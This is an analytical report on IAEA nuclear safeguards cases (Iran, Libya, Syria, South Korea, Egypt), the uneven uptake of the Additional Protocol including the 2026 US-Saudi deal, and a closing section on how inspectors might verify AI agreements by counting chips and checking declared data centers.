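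Iran had been under comprehensive safeguards since 1974. When inspectors first saw Natanz in February 2003, they found more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant, and underground halls meant for about 50,000. Iran's failure to declare Natanz earlier was not a violation, because no uranium had arrived and Iran was still under the old 180-day rule. The stricter rule of 1992, called modified Code 3.1, requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build it. Iran accepted this rule days after the visit.

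The visit led to questions about where Iran had tested its centrifuges, and those questions exposed the real violations. Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had used some of it in undeclared experiments. In November 2003, after its samples had revealed particles of highly enriched uranium, the IAEA reported that Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12. The Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006.

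### Fordow in 2009

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and that their intelligence services had been watching it for years. Iran had probably learned that they knew about the plant before it told the IAEA.

Inspectors visited Fordow in October. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year. Iran said it had chosen the site in 2007 as a backup in case someone bombed Natanz, but satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, Iran began Fordow under the Amad Plan, its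 crash weapons program of the early 2000s, to turn low-enriched uranium from Natanz into bomb material. The three are longstanding critics of Iran, but the early construction fits their account.

Once Fordow was under safeguards, inspectors could detect changes there themselves. In January 2023, an unannounced inspection found that Iran had connected two centrifuge cascades in a way it had not declared. Inspectors then took samples containing particles enriched to 83.7 percent, well above the declared 60 percent. Iran attributed this to unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels.

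### The archive and the uranium particles

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took about half a ton of files and computer disks on the Amad Plan. Israel shared the archive with the IAEA. That September its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN that Iran had kept nuclear equipment and material at another warehouse, in the Turquzabad district.

In 2019 and 2020, Iran was applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, so the IAEA could request complementary access. Inspectors visited Turquzabad in 2019, and Varamin and a place the IAEA calls Marivan in 2020 (IAEA, 2025). They found processed uranium at all three. Inspectors had visited a fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, in 2004, after the Institute for Science and International Security published images of its demolition. By then Iran had cleared the site so thoroughly that they could not take useful samples.

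The IAEA set out its findings in a report of 31 May 2025, which Albright and colleagues summarize. Iran's explanations come from its reply, circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

| Place | What the IAEA concluded | What Iran said |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Workers made neutron sources for implosion tests from undeclared uranium metal in 2003 | The city took the land for a road, and the IAEA closed the matter in 2004 |
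| Marivan | Engineers ran four explosive tests of full-scale hemispherical implosion systems in 2003 | It was a mine, later used for disposing of old munitions |
| Varamin | A pilot plant converted uranium until 2003 | It extracted sodium sulphate until 2004, and saboteurs may have left the uranium |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored equipment or material from the program there from 2009 to 2018 | It held ordinary goods and scrap, and saboteurs probably left the uranium |

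The IAEA concluded that the first three places were part of "an undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). It linked Turquzabad to the others through satellite images of shipping containers and through particles that matched uranium from a Tehran laboratory. The laboratory had once made about 10 kg of uranium metal, and the IAEA could not account for all of it. Ten kilograms of natural uranium is a thousandth of a significant quantity, so the missing metal mattered mainly as evidence of what Iran had been doing.

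Uranium dust is strong evidence of undeclared uranium work, but it cannot show that someone tested an implosion system. For evidence of such tests, the IAEA depended much more on documents and photographs, which Iran called Israeli forgeries. Iran also argued that the Board had closed the question of its past program in December 2015, but closing that agenda item did not settle questions about places the IAEA sampled years later. Sabotage is also a strained explanation for uranium at several sites that Iran had altered before inspectors arrived. Iran denies that it altered them to remove evidence.

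The IAEA also wrote in the report that it had no credible indication that Iran was still running an undeclared structured program of this kind. Iran quoted this finding in its reply.

Iran also pointed to how heavily it was inspected. In 2024 the IAEA carried out 493 inspections there, out of 682 in all 32 states that had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. Those figures show that Iran allowed extensive inspection of declared facilities, but they are little evidence of what was happening at undeclared ones, where inspectors had had no complementary access since February 2021.

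### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors.

In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to several undamaged facilities, including the Tehran Research Reactor, but not to the bombed ones. That month, at the request of France, Germany and Britain, the UN also reimposed the sanctions it had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, after the Board demanded more information. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, starting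 a war whose heaviest fighting lasted until April.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, for 13 June 2025. The stock included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 percent, the full amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Enriching it to 90 percent would be quick. By the standard formula for separative work, a plant that starts at 60 percent and discards its waste at 20 percent needs only about 1 percent of the effort per kilogram of product that it would need starting from natural uranium. Even after losing some uranium-235 in the waste, the plant would produce about nine significant quantities.

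Nobody outside Iran can confirm where this uranium is. The IAEA had known that some was in tunnels at Isfahan, and in February 2026 it reported that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance, but the traffic does not show whether anyone took out a few dozen containers. IAEA Director General Grossi said in June that most people believed the stock was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

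The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the bombing began on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it that day.

A diplomatic solution seemed possible for a few weeks in 2026. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would decide what happened to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to the Persian version of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

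In that report, GOV/2026/63, dated 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the location of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium is also unknown. Since the war began in February, inspectors have had access only to the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched material like Iran's every month, but had not seen it for 17 months. None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything.

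### Iran's legal case

Iran says it remains committed to safeguards but cannot apply them normally while the United States threatens more strikes. Its main legal argument is that the agreement contains no rules for wartime. In a September note that the newspaper Kayhan summarized, Iran cited the records of the committee that drafted the model agreement in 1970 and 1971, which it reads to mean that a war can halt safeguards in practice even while the agreement stays in force. Iran adds that the IAEA itself stopped work and withdrew its inspectors because of the danger.

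Iran also fears that inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets. In a November note carried by the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency, Iran pointed out that the United States sits on the Board and sees the IAEA's reports. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, told Nuclear Engineering International that the IAEA cannot claim a right to inspect bombed sites until there are rules for such inspections.

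The IAEA answers that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. The text favors the IAEA. Under the model agreement, safeguards last as long as the state belongs to the NPT, and Article 68 requires a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material, or if containment has changed enough that someone could remove the material. A bombed enrichment plant fits both descriptions, though Iran says the article was never meant for a military attack on this scale.

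Iran has a better argument about security, because an air force could use the exact location of 440.9 kg of uranium, and the IAEA cannot guarantee that no member government would misuse it. That risk could justify delaying some details or agreeing on special procedures. It hardly explains why Iran also kept inspectors out of the Tehran Research Reactor in 2026. The June 2025 strikes had not damaged the reactor, and inspectors had been there in autumn 2025.

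Western governments and Iran also disagree about whether the Security Council's older demands that Iran stop enriching uranium still apply. Western governments say the resolutions returned with the sanctions in September 2025, while Iran says they ended permanently under the 2015 deal. Either way, Iran must account for the uranium, because that duty comes from its safeguards agreement.

Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in stages. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that the Board was blaming the victim of the attacks, Mehr News reported in *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. On 12 November, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader,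 had urged the government to consider leaving the NPT, according to the Russian outlet The Insider.

### Libya and the BBC China

Libya had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1980, and inspectors regularly visited its Soviet-built research reactor at Tajoura. In the mid-1990s it began buying an enrichment program from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, and it declared none of what it bought. It received complete centrifuges, parts for many more and nearly 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. It also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type and obtained drawings of a nuclear bomb.

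American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the A. Q. Khan network by the early 2000s. In October 2003 they tracked centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia through Dubai to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, which was bound for Libya. The ship was diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers. Libya had already begun secret talks with Britain and the United States in March, but the seizure made further denial difficult. On 19 December Libya publicly gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

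People still disagree about why Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program. The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq, while others give more weight to years of sanctions and to negotiations that began before the war.

The IAEA had played no part in discovering Libya's program. Its inspectors reached Tripoli within days of the announcement, and Libya let them work as if the Additional Protocol were already in force. They found most of the centrifuge equipment still in storage. They also learned that Libyan scientists had irradiated uranium at Tajoura in the 1980s and separated a very small amount of plutonium, so some of the undeclared work had taken place at a reactor that inspectors routinely visited.

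Libya's records and equipment helped the IAEA trace Khan's suppliers in other countries. The agency could also compare dust on Libyan centrifuge parts with dust from Iran. In March 2004 Libya reported the arrival of another container of centrifuge parts that the intelligence services had missed in the search at Taranto. The Board found that Libya had violated its agreement but welcomed its cooperation, and the IAEA closed its special investigation in 2008.

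### The building at Dair Alzour

Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1992 but no Additional Protocol. Its only declared reactor was a tiny research unit near Damascus. Around 2001, Syria began constructing a large building in the desert at Dair Alzour, near the Euphrates. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007. Syria then cleared the wreckage and put up a new building on the site.

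The United States waited until April 2008 to give the IAEA its evidence, including photographs apparently taken inside the building during construction. U.S. officials said North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor for making plutonium. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, criticized Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could see it and the United States for telling the IAEA so late. An inspection in the summer of 2007 could have been decisive, though Syria might have refused one.

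Syria allowed inspectors to visit the bombed site only once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs. The IAEA considered this unlikely, partly because weapons makers use depleted uranium, not natural uranium. Inspectors also found unexpected uranium particles at the declared reactor near Damascus, and Syria then admitted to small undeclared experiments there.

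Syria refused further visits to Dair Alzour and to three other sites possibly connected with it. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, and some Western officials wanted it to, but it never did. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, based on the particles, the building's dimensions, its supply of cooling water and Syrian purchases. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The Security Council took no action.

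Progress resumed only after 13 years. In 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, inspectors took samples at the three other places, and samples from one contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new government promised full access. Inspectors returned to the contaminated place in June 2025 for more samples. The IAEA reported that September that the new authorities had no information that would explain the uranium. Officials who knew what had happened there may have fled or died, so access alone may not settle what Syria built.

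### South Korea and Egypt

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic energy institute had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. They had produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of 10 percent uranium-235 and a peak of 77 percent. The IAEA had previously asked to see the institute's laser work, but South Korea had refused because it was not yet required to allow access. The Additional Protocol entered into force there in February 2004 and probably prompted the disclosure, since inspectors could now insist on a visit.

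In 1997 inspectors using environmental sampling found traces of plutonium in shielded cells at a former reactor site in Seoul. South Korea eventually acknowledged that scientists there had separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. The IAEA Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. By 2008 the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for the country.

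In 2004 IAEA analysts found signs of undeclared uranium experiments in Egypt by reading papers published by current and former staff of its atomic energy authority. When inspectors followed up, Egypt admitted that it had failed to report some imported uranium, including about 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, and had irradiated small amounts of uranium in its research reactors. It said it had misunderstood its obligations, which is more believable because the scientists had published their results. As in South Korea, the Board did not find non-compliance.

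### Who detected what, and when

The next table also includes Iraq and North Korea. It shows how many years passed from the start of the undeclared work until information about it became public or reached the IAEA. Many starting dates are approximate.

| Undeclared work | Period | Years undetected | Source of first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, extra plutonium separation | 1989–1992 | 3 | IAEA samples |
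| South Korea, laser enrichment | 2000–2004 | 4 | The state, after IAEA questions |
| Syria, Dair Alzour | 2001–2007 | 6 | Foreign intelligence |
| Iran, Fordow | 2002–2009 | 7 | Foreign intelligence |
| Libya, centrifuges | 1995–2003 | 8 | Foreign intelligence |
| Iraq, enrichment | 1981–1991 | 10 | A defector and foreign intelligence |
| South Korea, plutonium | 1982–1997 | 15 | IAEA samples |
| Iran, centrifuges | 1985–2002 | 17 | Exiles, perhaps with a government's help |
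| Egypt, uranium experiments | 1980s–2004 | About 20 | Published papers read by the IAEA |
| Iran, Varamin | 1997–2018 | 21 | Archive taken by Israel |

Exiles, defectors or foreign governments revealed six of the ten cases, including every large enrichment program. The IAEA detected the other four itself. One of these was a serious weapons program in North Korea, which it found soon after inspections began there.

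The third column probably understates how long hidden programs normally last, because it leaves out programs that nobody has found, and the longest-lasting ones are the most likely to be missing. Suppose that two secret programs start every year from 1981 on, and that one is always discovered after 5 years and the other after 40. By the end of 2026, 41 of the first kind would have been discovered, but only 6 of the second. The discovered programs would have stayed hidden for an average of about 9.5 years, while the true average for all programs would be 22.5.

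The record also omits states that abandoned secret programs unnoticed, and any that never started because they expected inspectors to catch them. It therefore cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, and it probably understates how much safeguards deter cheating. Safeguards also influence how a state cheats. Iran, Libya and Syria might have built their secret plants at declared sites if inspectors had not been visiting those sites.

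The table also omits false alarms, such as the claims about Iraq in 2002. In 2007 diplomats in Vienna told the Los Angeles Times that most American intelligence passed to the IAEA about Iran had proved inaccurate. Tips that lead to empty buildings soon disappear from the record, so counting only well-known successes such as Natanz would make intelligence look far more reliable than it is.

Even accurate intelligence can be selective, as critics of the state-level concept feared. The Western powers kept quiet about Fordow for years, and Israel, which is outside the NPT, supplied much of the evidence against Iran. At Turquzabad, inspectors could check the intelligence by collecting their own dust samples. In 2026 the US State Department offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. An offer that large may bring in a real witness, but it also gives people a reason to invent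 stories, and the IAEA currently has no way to check them on the ground.

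## Which states have not accepted the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol binds only the states that choose to accept it. The IAEA's status list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, shows that 155 states had signed one by the end of 2024 and 143 had brought one into force. By 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 in force, 138 of them in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements and the other six in the five nuclear-weapon states and India. Guinea and Somalia have joined since, which should bring the total to 146.

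In 2025, 44 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had no protocol in force. Most of them have little or no nuclear material, such as Bhutan, Dominica and Tuvalu. By the end of 2024, twelve states had signed a protocol but not brought it into force. Many of these are small countries for which the paperwork has little urgency, but the twelve also included Iran, Algeria, which has two research reactors, and Belarus, which runs two power reactors. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria had not signed one.

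Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have no protocol either, and the IAEA does not carry out even the comprehensive safeguards that the protocol supplements in any of the three. Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular facilities. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009, and the IAEA now watches its enrichment plants mainly by satellite.

### Brazil and Argentina

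Brazil and Argentina ran secretive nuclear programs under military rule. In 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the IAEA works alongside them under a four-party agreement. The two governments argue that this arrangement already provides unusual assurance.

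ABACC, the joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency, is an effective check on declared nuclear material, because each country's nuclear engineers know what to look for in the other's plants and have a strong motive to look. But ABACC, like the IAEA under the rules that preceded the Additional Protocol, tracks material through declared plants, and its inspectors have no general right to enter other buildings.

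Brazil also has secrets to protect. It enriches uranium in centrifuges of its own design and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which the NPT allows. In 2004 it put screens around its centrifuges at Resende, and the IAEA had to negotiate how much its inspectors could see. Under the protocol, inspectors could also ask to enter the building where the navy is developing its reactor, and the rules on managed access do not explicitly cover military secrets. Brazil's worry has some basis, but a special arrangement for the naval buildings could probably address it. Brazil and the IAEA have been negotiating a special arrangement for the submarine's fuel since 2022.

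Brazil also has a political objection: the NPT commits the nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament, and Brazil's 2008 defense strategy rules out accepting further restrictions until they make progress. The complaint about disarmament is fair, but the refusal puts little pressure on the United States or Russia and mostly deprives other non-nuclear states of assurance about Brazil. Argentina has generally been less hostile to the protocol, but signing alone would strain its joint system with Brazil, and so far it has followed Brazil in not signing.

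### Egypt and Syria

Egypt has two research reactors, and Russia is building it four power reactors at El Dabaa. It has long refused to take on further nuclear obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT. Egypt agreed to the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 alongside a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, but no such zone exists. Refusing to sign the Additional Protocol is one of the few forms of leverage Egypt has left, but Israel has never shown much interest in making concessions in return for its signature. The refusal also leaves the IAEA with less access in a country where it has already found unreported experiments.

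Bashar al-Assad gave a different reason for Syria not accepting the protocol. In January 2011 he told the Wall Street Journal that if inspectors could come at any time, they could check anything under a nuclear pretext. By then Syria had refused to let inspectors return to the site of its bombed reactor, so he had more to lose from such visits than most leaders.

The government that replaced Assad let inspectors go where they asked without an Additional Protocol. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026), a Turkish news report, says that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the agency's General Conference in September 2026 that the safeguards questions left over from Assad's rule had been resolved. A later government could withdraw this cooperation without breaking any agreement.

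### Saudi Arabia's substitute

Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* notes. Until 2024 it also had a small quantities protocol. It now plans two power reactors and wants to enrich uranium. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that if Iran gets a nuclear weapon, his country will follow.

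Washington and Riyadh began discussing nuclear cooperation in 2009. The talks kept failing over the Additional Protocol, enrichment and reprocessing, and the role of American industry, according to Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. Saudi officials have explained their refusal to accept the protocol less fully than Brazil or Egypt has. The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* reports that they have pointed out they could buy from China or Russia instead.

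In July 2026 the two governments signed a deal that does not require the protocol. A 2019 US law restricts such deals with states that have not accepted the protocol, but the administration can waive the restriction by reporting to Congress, which it did (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The deal comes with a separate safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) compares it with the protocol:

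| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings to describe | All those on every nuclear site | Those on "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate |
| Notice | 24 hours, or 2 if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
| Environmental samples | Yes | Yes, at covered sites |
| Mines and ore mills | Yes | Apparently not, if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Undeclared places | Yes, to resolve a question | Apparently no right of access |

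If a question remains after a visit to a covered site, the two governments must consult the IAEA about how to resolve it. If a foreign government reported centrifuges in a warehouse outside Riyadh, inspectors would have no right under this text to go there. Their only option would be a special inspection, as it was for the IAEA in Iraq in 1990.

The US administration considers the arrangement an adequate substitute and says American involvement will make the Saudi program more transparent. It probably will at the covered sites. The deal could also lead to an enrichment plant after a two-year joint study. Enrichment would be limited to 5 percent uranium-235, though a further study could raise the limit to 20 percent. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the first study's findings are against building a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment without the United States after ten years.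 The Arms Control Association presumes that neither the protocol nor the new agreement would apply to that program.

In November 2026, Grossi called the inspection terms "a very satisfactory outcome" for the US-Saudi deal, but conceded that the Additional Protocol gives more access. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report, adds that he is running for UN Secretary-General and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. That makes his praise weaker evidence. The IAEA's Board must still approve the safeguards text before cooperation can begin. In early December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the deal itself to take effect within weeks, though the Congress elected in November might obstruct it.

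### Iran's record

Iran has started and stopped applying the protocol twice.

| Date | What Iran did | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | Signed, and began applying it voluntarily | Exiles had exposed Natanz, and Britain, France and Germany had negotiated with Iran |
| February 2006 | Stopped | The Board had reported Iran to the UN Security Council |
| January 2016 | Began applying it provisionally | The 2015 nuclear deal was taking effect |
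| February 2021 | Stopped | The United States had left the deal in 2018, and Iran's parliament had ordered the halt |

Iran signed the protocol 23 years ago and has applied it for about seven of those years. It could stop without violating the protocol because it had never ratified it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the government was to seek ratification in 2023, but the deal had collapsed by then.

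In September 2025 the *U.S. Statement* (2025) told the Board that Iran should be fully implementing its protocol. UN resolutions also call on Iran to apply and ratify it. Western governments consider those resolutions back in force, but Iran does not, and "calls upon" is weaker language than the Security Council uses for a firm order.

Iran has long refused to accept stricter rules than other non-nuclear states, and the Saudi deal strengthens its case. Nobody has found a record of concealment in Saudi Arabia like Iran's, which is a good reason to treat the two differently, but American negotiators will now find it harder to present the protocol as the rule for everyone.

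### The nuclear-weapon states and India

In the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA uses the protocols mainly to get information about dealings with other countries. The NPT lets these states have nuclear weapons, so an undeclared military plant there is no violation, and the IAEA does not try to show that none exists. China and Russia accept reporting but no visits, and Britain and France accept somewhat more. The United States adopted the whole model text but can exclude anything of direct national security significance. India, which built its bombs outside the NPT, has a short protocol that also omits complementary access. Governments that resent unequal treatment sometimes point to these texts, but the inequality, though real, comes from the NPT itself.

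### A required standard or a voluntary one

The EU told the IAEA's Board in June 2025 that a comprehensive agreement together with a protocol is the current standard for verification under the NPT. It called protocols "indispensable" for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material (statement reproduced in polit-X, 2025). The IAEA has a duty to check that declarations are complete. Supporters argue that a state that accepts this duty cannot reasonably refuse the access inspectors need to carry it out.

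States on the other side point out that they have concluded the safeguards agreement that Article III of the NPT requires. They never agreed that the IAEA could widen their obligations whenever it found a gap, and the Board approved the protocol as a voluntary text. Resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference describe joining as each state's sovereign decision. These states are right about the law, because acceptance by 138 states does not bind the other 44, but the EU has the better case on the merits, since Iraq and Iran showed that the access agreed in the 1970s was too narrow.

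NPT members review the treaty about every five years. In 2010 they agreed to encourage every state to conclude an Additional Protocol. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. The 2026 conference did not make the protocol compulsory either, and that September the Arms Control Association still described it as best practice that the NPT does not legally require.

Amending the NPT would be close to impossible. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the IAEA's Board at the time. Brazil and Argentina usually sit on the Board, so either could block an amendment. Even a successful amendment would bind only the states that ratified it.

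### What has moved states to join

Exporters can make the Additional Protocol a condition of sale, even though the NPT does not require it. In 2011 the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that they should sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states with a protocol in force. Until a state has one, it can still qualify by belonging to a regional accounting arrangement, as Brazil and Argentina do. Saudi Arabia belongs to no such arrangement, so the exception does not cover it, but the guidelines are not binding on suppliers. Australia, a major uranium exporter, has gone further and made the protocol a condition for selling uranium to states without nuclear weapons.

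The United Arab Emirates signed its protocol in April 2009 and also gave up enrichment and reprocessing. It concluded its nuclear deal with the United States the same year. The US condition may not have changed its decision, since it also wanted to reassure buyers and neighbors about its new program. But the deal has a clause that lets the UAE reopen the terms if another state in the region gets better ones, and the Arms Control Association warns that the UAE could now use that clause.

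Regional groups have brought many states into the Additional Protocol at once. On 30 April 2004, protocols took effect in all 15 countries then in the EU, and countries that joined the EU later acceded to the same text.

Governments under heavy pressure have signed quickly. Libya signed in March 2004, less than three months after giving up its weapons programs. Iraq signed in 2008 and began applying its protocol in 2010, and that December the Security Council lifted the nuclear restrictions it had imposed in 1991. Iran also signed under pressure, but it stopped applying the protocol when it was punished. Unlike Iran, Libya and Iraq ratified their protocols, which made stopping much harder.

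### What a refusal shows

A state with a secret nuclear plant risks exposure by joining the Additional Protocol, so it has more reason to stay out than a state with nothing to hide, which gives up little by joining. The protocol is therefore likely to be in force mostly in states where inspectors have nothing to find. A long list of members with clean records is weaker evidence that the protocol detects cheating than it appears, because few cheating states have been tested under it.

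States outside the protocol are not necessarily cheating. Suppose four of 180 states have hidden programs, and three of those four refuse the protocol. If 40 of the 176 honest states also stay outside it, for reasons like Brazil's or Egypt's or because they haven't done the paperwork, then 40 of the 43 states outside are honest.

| | Hidden program | No hidden program | Share with a hidden program |
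|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 3 | 40 | 7.0% |
| Accept | 1 | 136 | 0.7% |

In this invented example, a state that refuses the protocol is about ten times as likely to be cheating as one that accepts it, yet 93 percent of the states that refuse are innocent. Refusal would therefore justify closer scrutiny but not an accusation. Acceptance also proves little by itself. According to the IAEA, Iran was still storing material from its old weapons program at Turquzabad in 2016 and 2017, while it was applying the protocol.

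Refusal would be stronger evidence of a hidden program if fewer honest states refused. If only 5 of the 176 honest states refused, 3 of the 8 states refusing would have hidden programs, or 38 percent. Supply conditions help reduce honest refusals, because a government that objects only on principle would lose supplies by refusing. When a supplier waives the condition for one customer, other honest states have less reason to join, and the IAEA learns less from the next refusal.

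## Checking declared data centers and counting AI chips

The United States and China have opened a dialogue on AI, in which they plan to share good practice in testing advanced models and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions but put nothing about it in writing, and that Donald Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

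Researchers have nonetheless worked out how inspectors might check compliance with a stricter agreement, one that capped the size of AI models or required safety tests before release. Most of their proposals rely on controlling computing power, because companies train the most capable models on thousands of specialized chips that run together for months. Other inputs are harder to account for, because electricity has many other uses and the code for training a model fits on a hard drive.

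### Four tasks for inspectors

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from a framework that the IAEA uses and adapted it to AI. They assume that owners declare their large clusters (groups of AI chips under one owner's control) and report what they use them for. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

| What inspectors must establish | How a government could cheat |
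|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | It says a cluster trained a weather model when it trained something else |
| Declared uses are permitted | It openly declares a model that lacks a required safety test and hopes nobody notices |
| Declared clusters have no undeclared uses | It runs a secret job on a declared cluster between the reported ones |
| No undeclared clusters exist | It fills a hall with chips and tells nobody |

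The framework covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. If inspectors can establish all four points, nobody has broken the rules on that scale.

The first three rows concern clusters inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check them. The chips could keep a log of what they run, devices on the cables could record the data passing between chips, and power meters could show how hard the chips had worked. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training run on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. Special hardware could test a model without showing it to the inspectors. Companies would insist on this because a trained model is a valuable secret. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of this hardware in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic. But most of the technology needs more research, and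 until that research is done, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks.

With power meters, as in plutonium accounting, the measurement error on a large total can be big enough to hide a violation. Suppose a declared cluster has 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that in practice. In 30 days the cluster would perform about 10²⁵ operations. If the meters fix the total only to within 10 percent, the owner could hide 10²⁴ operations, as much as the strictest proposal would allow for an entire training run.

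Instruments only cover the clusters they are attached to, so inspectors could account for every operation in every declared cluster and still know nothing about an undeclared one. Similarly, inspectors at Tuwaitha could check the fuel in Iraq's declared reactors while enrichment machines ran in building 80. Baker and colleagues also count a hidden cluster inside a known data center as undeclared, which is the closest parallel to Tuwaitha.

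A government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared clusters but only 20 percent at hidden ones, the government will build a hidden cluster, and the agreement's effective detection rate will be 20 percent. Better instruments at the declared sites would not raise that rate. A government could also split a job, running half in unreported time on a declared cluster and half on a small hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for each task, perhaps half the overall one, so that two small violations cannot add up to a large one.

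### Why the count would start at the factory

Inspectors looking for a hidden cluster have no list of places to visit. But every cluster needs chips, and advanced AI chips come from very few factories. If inspectors record each chip as it leaves the factory and can later find all of them in declared data centers, none are left for a hidden cluster. Inspectors would then have a list to work from, as they do when they check whether a declaration is correct, but it would come from the manufacturers instead of the state under inspection.

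Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include a register of where chips are, and six would track production. The two researchers, from the Existential Risk Observatory, describe a supply chain with only a few companies at each important step:

- Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.
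- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. It also dominates advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory.
- Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Uranium has no comparable bottleneck. Many countries can produce it at home, as Iraq did, so there may be no foreign sale to report. Several states have also built centrifuge plants in secret. By contrast, Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex, and they expect it to remain so for the next few years.

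This concentration also means that the United States and China could not set up factory inspections alone. They would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so before chip counts could begin, negotiators would have to settle who would invite inspectors into TSMC's plants and under what authority.

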